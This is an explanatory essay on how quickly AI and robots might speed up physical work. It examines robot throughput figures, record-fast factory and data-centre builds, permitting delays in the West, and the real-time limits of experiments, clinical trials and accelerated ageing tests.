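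Comparisons with people are rarer. Positronic Robotics runs a public leaderboard for robots that move goods from one bin to another, and the company's *How Do You Know If a Robot Is Getting Better?* puts the best model at 5% of human throughput. Nebius, a partner in the project, says the leaderboard records units per hour separately from the average time between failures or requests for help, so high speed doesn't mask frequent stoppages.

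Robots in commercial use do better on jobs that suit them. *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) includes an account by the robot maker Ultra of a machine that packed customers' orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with remote staff stepping in when it got stuck. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) gives its rate as 165 items an hour, or about one every 22 seconds. Those figures come from the companies and include no comparison with a human packer. Epoch AI finds that commercial robots handle objects reliably mostly in simple tasks and controlled settings, with warehouse picking as the clearest case.

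#### Humanoids

Figure's robots have come closest to human speed in a public test. In May 2026 the company had them sort parcels for ten hours against an intern, Aimé Gérard. The task was to pick up each parcel and place it on a conveyor with the barcode facing down. Spider's Web's *Robot za miliardy przegrał z praktykantem. To jest złoto* (2026) reports that Gérard sorted 12,924 parcels, at 2.79 seconds per parcel, and the robots sorted 12,732, at 2.83 seconds.

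Those times are exactly ten hours divided by the number of parcels, so Gérard's 2.79 seconds includes his meal and rest breaks. If the breaks totaled an hour, he took about 2.5 seconds per parcel while working, and the robots ran at roughly 89% of his pace. He also had no training for the job.

Figure ran the contest on its own premises. During a longer run there, robots sometimes misjudged a grip or dropped a bag, and the conveyor carried the same parcels back to the start, according to techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours*. The test is good evidence of speed and stamina on one simple task, but much weaker evidence of how often a real sorting centre would have to correct mistakes.

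Chinese manufacturers report lower figures for factory work. Jacobs writes in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that UBTech puts its Walker S2 at 30 to 50% of a worker's productivity in jobs such as stacking boxes and moving parts between stations. UBTech is aiming for 80% by 2027. Zhang Hanwen, who runs the sewing-technology company Aitu, told the Chinese outlet 潮新闻 that his company's prototype reaches 20 to 30% of human efficiency when loading and unloading cloth (*人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？*, 2026). At a trade fair, the prototype took ten seconds just to bring a piece of fabric to the table. Companies have little reason to understate their own robots' performance, so these figures are probably more informative than a promotional video.

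### Output per week

A robot can produce more by moving faster, working longer hours or failing less often. A full-time employee works about 40 of the week's 168 hours, so a robot that never stopped could match one employee's weekly output at 24% of human speed.

Suppose a person finishes 100 units an hour, or 4,000 in a 40-hour week. A robot takes 72 seconds per attempt, which is half human speed, and charging and maintenance take up 10% of its 168-hour week. One attempt in twenty fails, and each failure adds five minutes while a remote operator fixes it. With those stoppages, an attempt takes 87 seconds on average. The robot makes about 6,260 attempts in its 151 working hours, and about 5,900 succeed, so it produces almost one and a half times as much as the person.

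| Change to this robot | Good units per week |
|---|---|
| None | 5,900 |
| It works only 40 hours | 1,600 |
| It moves twice as fast | 10,100 |
| Each failure costs 30 minutes | 3,200 |
| Each failure costs 30 minutes, and it moves twice as fast | 4,100 |
| Each failure costs 30 minutes, but only 1% of attempts fail | 6,000 |

A robot could plausibly lose half an hour to each failure at night if nobody is on site. It would then produce less than the person, and doubling its speed would add less than 30% to its output, whereas cutting failures from 5% to 1% would nearly double it. Quoted speeds often leave out this lost time. *Mulligan* (2026) explains that average completion times usually cover only successful attempts, so a fair measure of throughput must also count the time a robot spends failing.

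By this arithmetic, a robot working at UBTech's 30 to 50% could outproduce one employee, while one at Aitu's 20 to 30% would roughly break even. If a factory already employs people round the clock, however, a robot adds no working hours. At half human speed, it halves the output of its workstation until the owner installs a second one.

Longer hours can also shorten lead times. A person who starts a ten-hour job at nine on Monday morning and works eight-hour days finishes at eleven on Tuesday morning. A robot that works at half the speed but runs through the night without a failure finishes at five that morning.

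Batteries make continuous work harder for mobile robots. In Figure's parcel run, according to Spider's Web, one robot sorted while two others stood on chargers. Three robots sharing one position around the clock each work 56 hours a week, only 1.4 times as long as an employee on a 40-hour week. Agility Robotics says that its Digit 5 runs for 90 minutes on a nine-minute charge and can work more than 20 hours a day. The previous model needed an hour of charging for every two hours of work, which limited it to 16 hours a day. A fixed arm that runs on mains power doesn't have to stop to charge.

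### Which limits better AI would lift

One way to tell whether software or hardware limits a robot is to have a person control it. If the person does the job well, the hardware is capable of it. Tesla's humanoids served drinks at an event in October 2024, apparently under remote control, and Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) concludes that the hardware was good enough for bar work but the software was not. The test can underestimate the hardware, because remote control is itself clumsy. In *Flash ALOHA*, the usual method, steering the robot through a second pair of arms, was far slower for inserting a battery than the researchers' own method, even with experienced operators.

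Much of the time that robots now lose comes from pauses, which better AI should reduce. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a test in which OpenAI's Astra model directed a pair of arms to stand three bottles upright. The median time was 16.6 minutes, because the arms kept waiting for the model's next response. Researchers then let the same model send several commands at once and adjust the speed of the same arms. The median fell to four minutes, which is still very slow for three bottles, and successes rose from five in ten to ten in ten.

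Robots are also getting better at recovering from errors. Figure claims that its robots can reset themselves when they get stuck, according to Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test*. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025) describes training a model on its own mistakes and on corrections from human operators. This more than doubled throughput on some of the hardest tasks, and a robot made espresso from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m. Part of the time each coffee takes is spent on grinding and brewing, which a faster robot would not shorten.

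AI may save the most time in setting up new tasks. Xu and colleagues needed one to ten hours of demonstrations for each task, followed by 15 minutes to five hours of practice, not counting resets and other overheads. Physical Intelligence now reports that a single general model is as fast and robust as its earlier specialist models. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization*, the model also folded T-shirts with 80% success on a type of arm for which the company had collected no folding data. Factory set-up is still slower than those results suggest. A reporter for 潮新闻 found that humanoids on trial at a Zeekr car plant had gone back to the laboratory for more adjustment.

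Faster thinking does not change an arm's power, stiffness or grip strength, or how quickly its motors shed heat. How much the rest of the hardware limits robots is disputed. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist, agree that today's humanoids are not very useful but disagree about why. Cotra thinks the main reason is weak control software. Lee points to the human hand's many touch sensors and to durability, since a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week would not pay for itself. Binder sides with Cotra and notes that people have used remotely operated machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s.

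The evidence on speed mostly supports Cotra, since the same arms became two to four times faster with different software. Lee's point about durability remains unsettled, because a run of a few days cannot show how a joint will hold up after a year.

Better planning can also get around some hardware limits by changing the work. Binder suggests mounting tools directly on a robot's arm, so the robot doesn't need fingers to hold them. A planner can also bring parts closer by moving the shelf. For the same load and power, halving the distance cuts the time for the move by 37%.

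## What the fastest construction projects show

If a company has built a car factory in ten months and similar factories usually take three years, the extra time is not physically necessary. A record build is often better evidence of how fast construction can go than a calculated minimum, because it includes steps that an analyst might forget.

But only part of that gap is waste. The record-setting builder may have hired ten times as many workers, or done months of work before the official start. A fair comparison requires knowing which events counted as the start and finish, how many people worked and in what shifts, and what they had prepared beforehand.

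### Tesla's factory in Shanghai

The original reports on Tesla's first Chinese car factory don't match either of the two figures in circulation, 168 days of construction or 8 months from groundbreaking to trial production.

The 168 days are the working days it took to supply the factory with power. Zhang (2019), in *Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory Powers Up*, counts them from the formal application for a grid connection to the first electricity on 17 October 2019. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* (2019) then presented the number beneath its headline as the time from permits to a finished plant, although the article's text linked it to the electricity supply. On a five-day week, 168 working days would be nearly eight months. State Grid, the national power company, said the job took six months, according to Bloomberg News (2019), so its crews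 presumably worked most weekends.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, is the source of the 8-month figure. Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* gives 10 months from groundbreaking to being ready for production, which the dated events support.

| Date | Event | Months after groundbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | Tesla signs the agreement with Shanghai | −6 |
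| October 2018 | Tesla secures the land | −3 |
| 7 January 2019 | Groundbreaking ceremony | 0 |
| 19 August 2019 | First-phase buildings pass inspection | 7.4 |
| 17 October 2019 | Grid power arrives | 9.3 |
| 23 October 2019 | Tesla reports trial production of whole cars | 9.5 |
| 30 December 2019 | Employees receive the first cars | 11.7 |

Even counting from the groundbreaking date slightly understates the construction time, because work on the site was already under way in December 2018, according to InsideEVs. The German broadcaster DW says the factory took 15 months, which fits the time from securing the land to the first customer deliveries in January 2020.

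Tesla saved time by overlapping the stages. Tang (2019), in *Tesla to Open Shanghai Gigafactory by Year End, City Official Says*, reported at the start of July that Tesla was already installing production equipment, about seven weeks before the inspection described by Liao (2019), in *Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory Wraps Up First Phase on Path to Finish Line*. Construction crews worked in several shifts. The state helped too. Ivan Su, an analyst at Morningstar, told Bloomberg Businessweek that Tesla got land and loans from state-owned banks unusually quickly, and that he was surprised by how fast the government gave approvals.

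Other companies in the area had needed at least 17 months for a comparable structure, according to InsideEVs. The grid connection took about half the average time for projects of its size, and a third less time than the previous fastest. The speed does not seem to have cost much extra, since Tesla reports spending about 65% less per unit of capacity than on its American production line for the same car.

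The headline omits Tesla's head start. The company already made the Model 3 in California, so it had a finished design and years of experience with the car's production problems, and it imported many of the early parts. The factory's first phase could make 150,000 cars a year, less than a third of the planned total. In October 2019 Tesla still lacked its full manufacturing licence.

Tesla has since come close to repeating this. Its battery plant in the same district began operating nine months after groundbreaking in May 2024, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production* (2025). That plant cost 1.45 billion yuan, compared with an estimated 16 billion for the first phase of the car factory, so it was probably much simpler to build.

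### xAI's Colossus data centre

In September 2024 Elon Musk announced that his AI company xAI had brought a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips online in 122 days "from start to finish". Fortune (2024) reported that xAI had selected the Memphis site only in June. Since 122 days before the start of September is early May, the count seems to begin before xAI chose the site, and it is unclear what event it begins from. Much of the other testimony comes from suppliers. Supermicro, which provided servers, sponsored the tour that Kennedy describes in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build*.

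xAI did not have to put up a building. It moved into a vacant Electrolux appliance factory, as Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* recounts. Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus* adds that the factory came with 15 megawatts of power, and that Musk had received quotes of 18 to 24 months for building a data centre. Introl sells data-centre services, so its account deserves some caution.

With servers and cooling, 100,000 of these chips need roughly 150 megawatts. The regional power company approved a supply of more than 100 megawatts, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer*, but xAI ran gas turbines on the site rather than wait for grid power. The county did not grant an air permit for fifteen of the turbines until July 2025.

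The 122 days also exclude the time spent making the chips. Advanced chips take months to make, so the manufacturer must have started most of them before the 122 days began. Installing them in Memphis took 19 days. xAI says it then doubled the system in about 92 more days.

Colossus is good evidence of how fast crews can fit out an empty building when the equipment is ready. A country building a hundred such centres would need chips, transformers and a building for each one, so Colossus is weak evidence of how fast that could be done.

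### A ship, a tower and a hospital

In November 1942 a shipyard in Richmond, California, launched the cargo ship *Robert E. Peary* four days and fifteen hours after laying its keel. It was one of about 2,700 Liberty ships that American yards built to a standard design during the Second World War. The famous figure covers only the time to launch. The ship still needed finishing, and the yard delivered it about seven and a half days after laying the keel.

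The first Liberty ships took around eight months to build, and the average eventually fell to about six weeks from keel laying to delivery. The record ship took seven and a half days by the same measure, between five and six times as fast as a typical ship built late in the program. The yard achieved this by working day and night and by assembling large sections before laying the keel, but it did not regularly build ships this fast. The fall in the average is more useful to a forecaster because it covers whole yards and thousands of ships rather than one publicity effort.

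Fast building also spread a defect through the fleet. Many of the welded hulls cracked, and a few ships broke in two. The cracks were largely caused by brittle steel and the shape of the hatch corners, which engineers worked out only after many of the ships were at sea.

The Chinese company Broad Group made a similar claim in 2015, saying it had put up a 57-storey tower in Changsha in 19 working days. Its workers had spent four and a half months making the 2,736 modules in a factory. They had also assembled the first 20 storeys the year before, so the 19 days combine two periods of work separated by a long break. The tower took more than five months, counting from the first module and leaving out the break. That is still very fast compared with the average American apartment building, which takes more than a year and a half, though that time includes foundations and finished interiors.

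Prefabrication shortens a customer's wait only if the factory has already made the parts. A company that kept finished modules in stock could put up the next tower in weeks, but its yearly output would still depend on how fast the factory made modules.

Emergency hospitals come closest to starting from nothing. Work on Wuhan's Huoshenshan Hospital began on the evening of 23 January 2020, and the builders handed over the 1,000-bed hospital on 2 February. About 7,000 people worked there around the clock, joining prefabricated rooms on a prepared slab. The designers adapted a hospital that Beijing had built during the 2003 SARS outbreak, so they avoided most of the usual planning.

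Seven thousand people working for ten days put in 70,000 days of labour. A crew of 200 would need almost a year to do as much, even without a day off. Much of the speed therefore came from having so many people on the site at once, which was possible because the hospital was low and spread out. That many people could not work on one small house. Huoshenshan was also a temporary building that closed within three months.

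### Why the same factory takes longer in the West

Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory takes 6 to 9 months at best in China, where 10 to 12 is usual, and two years or more in most Western countries. They assume that ordinary engineers and workers build it. The nine-month figure is well supported, since Tesla's two Shanghai plants each took about that long to reach trial production or operation. Six months is more speculative. For that figure, they assume enormous demand and unlimited money, and their main example is the Tesla factory, listed at 8 months.

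Conversions of existing plants suggest where Western projects lose time. Denain and Rivière find that a full refit of an American car plant can take 6 to 10 months, and that Ford needed 8 to 10 months to convert its large Louisville plant to electric vehicles. American crews can evidently install a production line about as quickly as Chinese crews put up a whole factory. Most of the extra year or more that Western projects take is probably spent on the site, permits, the building and its connections to power and water.

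Tesla's own factories allow a nearly controlled comparison. The Shanghai factory took 12 months from groundbreaking to the first customer deliveries. The factory in Austin, Texas, took about 21 months, from July 2020 to April 2022, and the one near Berlin took about 25, counting from February 2020, when Tesla could begin clearing trees. The comparison isn't exact, because the pandemic disrupted both later projects and the Austin factory is much bigger. Still, Texas is not known for strict planning rules, which suggests that permits explain only part of the difference.

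#### The permit for Tesla's Berlin factory

Tesla applied for an environmental permit for its Berlin plant in December 2019 and planned to start production in July 2021. The authorities let it build before they gave final permission (IndustryWeek, *Tesla Finally Gets Green Light to Start Production in Germany*, 2022). By April 2021 the plant was almost finished, but the permit still had no date, and Tesla complained about this in a letter (Bloomberg News, *Tesla Bemoans ‘Irritating’ Approval Process for Berlin Plant*, 2021). Brandenburg approved the plant on 4 March 2022. Its economics minister, Jörg Steinbach, counted two years, two months and two weeks since the application (electrive, *Environmental approval granted for Giga Berlin*, 2022).

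Construction continued during most of those 26 months, so the permit delayed production only once the rest of the factory was ready. That delay was about eight months, measured from Tesla's July 2021 target. But Fortune (2021) called the target ambitious, and Tesla did not hold its completion party until October 2021, so the real delay may have been closer to five months.

Tesla caused some of the delay. According to InsideEVs, Brandenburg's environment ministry confirmed that the company had substantially changed its plans and that this had forced another round of public consultation. Water was the other big problem. *Elon Musk laughed at the idea that Tesla's German Gigafactory would use too much water* (Raymunt and Wilkes, 2022) listed it among the main reasons the plant was still closed six months after Musk dismissed the idea that the factory might deplete the local supply.

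AI direction would have helped with only part of this. It could have produced a complete application at the start and avoided the second consultation. Residents would still have needed time to read the plans and object. Better paperwork would not have settled the argument over water, because other people also used that water.

#### Power, labour and suppliers

Without the permit delay, the Berlin factory would still have taken 17 to 20 months, roughly twice as long as Shanghai's took to begin trial production. Longer working hours in Shanghai account for some of the difference. American building sites stand idle for most of the week, and a site that runs two or three shifts gets far more done each week. It also needs more workers, and Western builders may struggle to find them. Denain and Rivière estimate that building one of Tesla's very large factories takes about 2,000 workers.

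Connecting a factory to the grid can take longer than building it. The Shanghai factory's connection required nearly 17 km of new ducts and 55 km of cable, yet State Grid finished it in half the usual time. In parts of Europe and the United States, a large new customer can wait years for a connection. A grid company with better software and different rules could shorten the studies and queues that take up some of that time. The rest is spent making transformers and building lines, which requires factories and crews.

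Distance from suppliers matters most when something goes wrong. A builder can replace a faulty part the same afternoon if the supplier is across town, but has to wait a month or pay for air freight if the supplier is across an ocean. Denain and Rivière observe that Chinese makers of robot parts are in the same clusters as their customers, and that this lets them improve their products much faster than scattered competitors.

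### Would institutions give way?

Permits and consultations exist because people chose them, so people could also remove them. Whether they would do so for AI-directed industry is disputed.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread only as fast as people and organisations can adapt to it. Their main precedent is the electric motor. Factory owners took about forty years to get its full benefit, because they had to redesign their buildings and their workers' jobs around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous, partly because of regulation and partly because developers have to learn from real use, which takes time.

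Binder agrees that rules would slow the robots down but doubts that they could stop them. If one American state bans an automated factory, the investor can build it in a neighbouring one. If the United States holds back, China gains the larger industrial base, and an agreement between the two would still have to bind every other country. He also expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains, presumably because an employer could give them existing jobs without first rebuilding the factory.

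The Berlin factory supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Brandenburg's government wanted the plant and Tesla was ready to invest billions, but the approval took more than two years. Germany moved much faster in the spring of 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine put its gas supply at risk. Parliament passed a law that let terminals for liquefied gas skip the usual environmental impact assessment, and the first one, at Wilhelmshaven, opened that December after about 200 days of construction. It was built quickly partly because it used a chartered ship that already carried the processing equipment. Even so, the law shows that a cautious country can remove a major permit requirement within months when the threat is serious enough.

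Narayanan and Kapoor's point about learning is harder to get around. A parliament can waive an assessment, but any defect the assessment would have found is still there. The Liberty ships show what can follow. Builders who copy a design a thousand times before the first copy has been through a winter may have to repair all thousand, so even a builder with no regulator has a reason to go slowly at first.

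Binder's argument also has a weakness. Competition has not made Western countries build as fast as China, although they have known about the difference for years. France took 17 years to connect its Flamanville 3 reactor to the grid, while Chinese reactors commonly take five to seven. Binder could reply that an automated economy would bring far larger gains than a reactor, and that a single willing country would be enough. That country would still need equipment from abroad at first. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that pattern the most advanced chips, and governments already restrict where it may sell them. A few governments could therefore slow the start more than his argument suggests, at least until somebody found another source.

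He also treats a few years of delay as negligible, because nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for estimating when the expansion will happen, but less so for predicting who will lead it, since by his own arithmetic a head start of even two years would be a large advantage.

The record supports Binder on permits, because governments have repeatedly waived permits or sped them up when they saw a strong enough reason. An estimate for the fastest place in the world can start from Shanghai's nine or ten months, but one for a particular Western country should include the longer delays until its government has changed the rules.

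### How much faster robot crews might build

In the calculations behind his article, Binder judges that robot crews working around the clock, with AI running the logistics, could plausibly cut the construction time of large structures to between three and six months. He takes about six months as today's best practice, citing Tesla's 168 days, but that figure is for the grid connection. The factory's first-phase buildings took seven and a half months, which is a better baseline. Cutting that to six months would save about a fifth of the time, and cutting it to three would save about three-fifths.

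Six months seems achievable. The Shanghai crews already worked in shifts, so robots would add fewer hours there than on an ordinary American site, but builders could still save time by making more of the structure in factories and using cement that hardens faster. Three months would be much harder. Even at record speed, State Grid needed six months to connect the Shanghai factory, so a building finished in three would lack full power unless somebody had applied for the connection early or brought in generators, as xAI did. Binder's range is a judgement, because no robot crew has yet built a large factory.

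## Experiments and tests that need real time

The first robot crew to build a large factory will run into problems that nobody predicted, and so will the first plant to use a new chemical process. Engineers rarely know in advance how fast a seal will wear in dusty air, or whether an impurity in the ore will ruin a catalyst. Better reasoning can narrow the possibilities, but often only a trial can show which is right.

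Trials usually come in rounds. Engineers run a batch side by side, study the results and use them to design the next batch. A rough estimate of the time this takes is

total time = successive rounds × (design + set-up + run + measurement)

Suppose a company is developing a protective coating. Each round takes 5 days to design, 2 days to set up, and 7 days to run and measure, so 20 rounds take 280 days. If AI makes the design instant and robots cut the set-up to half a day, the 20 rounds take 150 days. Running and measuring account for 140 of those, so even an instant set-up would save only ten more. Getting below 140 days requires fewer rounds or shorter runs. With the half-day set-up, five rounds would take 37.5 days.

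### Parallel trials and simulation

Running more trials at once can reduce the number of rounds. Suppose engineers want to find the highest temperature at which a part survives, to within a thousandth of the possible range. One trial per round halves the remaining range, while m evenly spaced trials per round divide it by m + 1.

| Trials per round | Rounds | Total trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
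| 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 999 | 1 | 999 |

Going from ten rounds to three takes 17 extra trials, while going from three to one takes nearly a thousand more. If robots make trials cheap, running everything in one round may still be worthwhile. With many unknowns, it becomes impossible. A mixture of ten ingredients, each at one of ten levels, has ten billion versions, so the results of each round have to guide what to try in the next.

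Parallel trials are also good at measuring rare, random failures. If 3,000 devices all pass a test, an engineer can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand would fail it. With enough test benches, testing 3,000 devices takes no longer than testing one. But running 3,000 pumps for a day cannot show whether a pump will wear out in its eighth year.

Simulation can replace a trial when engineers know the equations and material properties well, as they often do for airflow, stress and heat. It lets them discard most bad designs without building anything, but it does not reveal a failure that the equations leave out. Anyone simulating a Liberty ship in 1941 would have used the designers' data on steel, and would probably have missed the brittleness that later cracked the hulls.

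*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, covers Narayanan's argument that products that deal with the public, such as self-driving cars, must be used in real conditions before their failures appear. Developers have to wait for data from that use, and people may be reluctant to serve as test subjects. A bigger fleet covers kilometres faster, but cars that start driving in the northern hemisphere in June won't meet ice until winter unless their owner sends some to the southern hemisphere.

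### Durations that biology sets

Experiments on living things are among the slowest to run. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei gives rough figures of days or weeks for growing cells, months or more for animal experiments, and often years for experiments on people, or decades when the outcome is long-term.

Part of this delay comes from waiting for cells to divide. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can divide about every 20 minutes in ideal conditions, while human cells in a dish typically take about a day. Growing one cell into a million takes 20 divisions, which is under seven hours for the bacterium and nearly three weeks for the human cell. Starting with a thousand human cells instead of one would halve the wait.

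Mice are pregnant for about three weeks, and their young can breed at six to eight weeks old, so a generation takes roughly ten weeks. Breeders traditionally crossed mice for about ten generations to move a gene from one strain into another, which took two years. Genetic testing halved the number of generations by showing which pups to breed from, and editing the gene directly in a fertilised egg can now avoid most of the crossing, although the mice still grow at the same rate. Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* gives a similar example, in which one-step methods of joining pieces of DNA have replaced multi-step ones over the past 15 years.

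#### Follow-up in clinical trials

Pfizer and BioNTech began the main trial of their COVID-19 vaccine on 27 July 2020, and American regulators authorised emergency use on 11 December. Volunteers received two doses three weeks apart. The regulators wanted at least half of them to have two months of follow-up after the second dose, so the trial would have taken nearly three months even if everyone had joined on the first day. The trial also needed enough people to catch the disease, and the final analysis counted 170 cases among about 43,000 volunteers. More volunteers would have produced those cases sooner but would not have shortened the two-month follow-up.

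Amodei thinks regulators should arguably have approved the mRNA vaccines in about two months instead of nine. That would have meant accepting a shorter follow-up and knowing less about side effects. Many people would accept that in a pandemic, but probably not for a hay fever drug.

Trials of treatments for slow diseases take much longer. The ATLAS trial tested whether women with breast cancer should take the drug tamoxifen for ten years instead of five. It began recruiting in 1996 and published its main results in 2012. One group took the drug for five years longer than the other, and much of the benefit appeared only after those extra five years had ended.

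Better drugs would speed up some trials. Amodei argues that much of the delay comes from having to measure the effects of drugs that barely work. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so testing a drug that works twice as well takes about a quarter as many patients, who can be recruited sooner. A strong effect also shows up earlier. But if most relapses happen after year five, researchers cannot show before then that even a perfect drug prevents them.

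### Surrogate measures

Researchers can shorten a trial by measuring a surrogate, which is something that changes early and predicts the outcome they care about. In HIV trials, they measure the amount of virus in the blood after some months instead of waiting years to see who develops AIDS. This has worked well because the virus causes the disease and the drugs act on the virus.

Other surrogates have misled doctors. After a heart attack, people with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of those drugs with a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, so they would have looked successful in a trial that measured only heart rhythm.

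Industry also uses early measurements to predict the results of long tests. Fully charging and discharging a battery 1,000 times takes 83 days if each cycle takes two hours. In 2019, researchers from Stanford, MIT and the Toyota Research Institute used data from batteries' first 100 cycles to predict how long they would last, with an average error of about 9%. All the batteries were of one commercial type, so the method may need new data before it works on another chemistry.

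AI could find better surrogates in old records, but someone has to wait the full time at least once to check that a surrogate predicts the real outcome. The wait does not have to delay production if the maker is willing to sell the product while the long test is running.

### Accelerated ageing

Heat speeds up many of the chemical reactions that make products fail. Engineers can therefore imitate years of use in a few weeks by running a product hot. The usual estimate comes from the Arrhenius equation:

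speed-up = exp[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

Here T₁ is the normal temperature and T₂ the test temperature, both in kelvin. E is the activation energy, the energy barrier the reaction has to overcome, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin.

If the activation energy is 0.7 eV, a common assumption for electronics, a product that normally runs at 25 °C ages 96 times faster in a test at 85 °C, so ten years of ageing take 38 days. The speed-up is e^4.56, where the exponent is E/k (about 8,120 K) multiplied by the difference between 1/T at the two absolute temperatures (about 0.00056 per K).

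The result is very sensitive to the activation energy.

| Activation energy | Speed-up | Days to imitate ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 eV | 26 | 140 |
| 0.7 eV | 96 | 38 |
| 0.9 eV | 354 | 10 |

An engineer who assumes an activation energy of 0.7 eV when the true value is 0.5 eV will stop the test after 38 days, when it has simulated only 2.7 years of aging. Engineers can measure the true value by testing at several temperatures, but the cooler tests take longer.

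The formula also assumes that the same process causes failure at both temperatures. Suppose a part can fail in two ways. At 25 °C, a reaction with an activation energy of 0.7 eV would destroy it after 20 years, and corrosion with an activation energy of 0.3 eV would destroy it after five. Heating the part to 85 °C speeds up the corrosion only sevenfold, so it would take 258 days to destroy the part, but the reaction does so after 76. An engineer who sees only this failure would calculate that the part lasts 20 years at 25 °C, when corrosion would actually destroy it after five.

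Some failures are caused by cold or movement. Charging a lithium-ion battery in freezing weather can deposit metallic lithium inside it, which a test in a hot oven would never show. Robot joints wear through use, so their makers can imitate years of part-time work by running them day and night. This barely shortens the test for a robot that already works 150 hours a week, because it is idle for only 18.

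### What automated laboratories have shortened

#### Protein synthesis

In a recent example, OpenAI connected its language model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in an extract of broken-open bacteria. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of experiments over six months in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, and robots dispensed them into plates with 384 tiny wells, kept them warm for about 20 hours and measured how much of a fluorescent protein each had made. Each plate tested 78 mixtures four times, and the six rounds used 480 plates.

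The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein. The best published recipe cost $698, so the saving was 40%.

Six incubations of 20 hours add up to five days, or about 3% of the six months. The 480 plates did not all run at once, and some stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy, but incubation clearly took up only a small part of the project. GPT-5 shortened design and analysis, and the robots shortened set-up and made very large rounds possible. People still prepared and loaded the chemicals, changed solutions that were hard to dispense accurately, and bought new ingredients that GPT-5 suggested. The first three rounds took about 40 days each, and the last three about 20. A round with a 20-hour incubation could plausibly take two or three days if the chemicals were ready and the laboratory had enough machines.

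The lower cost was only partly due to GPT-5. Between the third and fourth rounds, staff also improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, and gave the model internet access and the paper containing the previous best recipe. The $422 figure comes from small tubes that people filled by hand. In the robots' plates, the same mixture yielded about a tenth as much protein per litre, probably because less oxygen reached it. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the results cover one protein and one production system. When Smith and colleagues used another of the top mixtures to make twelve other proteins, they could detect nine.

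#### Flow chemistry

A laboratory at North Carolina State University shortened the wait for measurements. It makes materials by pumping chemicals through a narrow channel, where they react as they flow. Older laboratories of this kind set one mixture, waited for the output to become steady and took one reading. Milad Abolhasani, who leads the work, says in AIChE's *Speeding Up “Self-Driving” Labs* that a ten-minute reaction meant waiting 20 to 30 minutes for each measurement.

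His group instead changes the mixture continuously and takes a reading every half second. Software then works out what each reading would have been under steady conditions. According to NC State's *Researchers Hit ‘Fast Forward’ on Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025), this produced at least ten times as much data in the same time. The group tested the method on quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor crystals.

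A ten-minute reaction still takes ten minutes, but new material leaves the channel continuously, so the laboratory is never idle. Collecting ten times as much data probably doesn't produce ten times as much knowledge, because two readings half a second apart come from nearly identical mixtures. The method also works only if instruments can measure the product as it flows past, so it would not help with a coating that needs a week in salt water.

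#### Catalysts

Choosing better experiments can matter more than performing them faster. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) reports that the chemist Ted Sargent and his colleagues found a record-performing catalyst for making propylene in five weeks, compared with an estimated 60 weeks of conventional work. Nobody carried out the conventional search to check that estimate. The chemists could inspect and edit the model that predicted which catalysts would work, adding what they knew about how molecules stick to a surface. This presumably saved time mainly by helping them avoid unpromising candidates. A factory would also need to know how long the catalyst lasts, and finding that out could easily take longer than five weeks.

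### Amodei on the limits of intelligence

In his essay, Amodei tries to work out how far such gains could go. He borrows the economic idea of marginal returns, meaning how much one more unit of something adds. Just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot, a laboratory waiting for its cells to grow gains little from another genius. He thinks the main limits in biology are poor data, slow experiments and the complexity of living things, with rules and bureaucracy added once a treatment reaches human trials.

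He still expects large returns. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few researchers tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than waiting for results. Many could also have been made sooner. Scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, for about 25 years before anyone realised that it could edit genes.

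From this, Amodei predicts that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He thinks that would include preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers, according to McCarty's summary in *Levers for Biological Progress*. Amodei calls the tenfold figure a guess.

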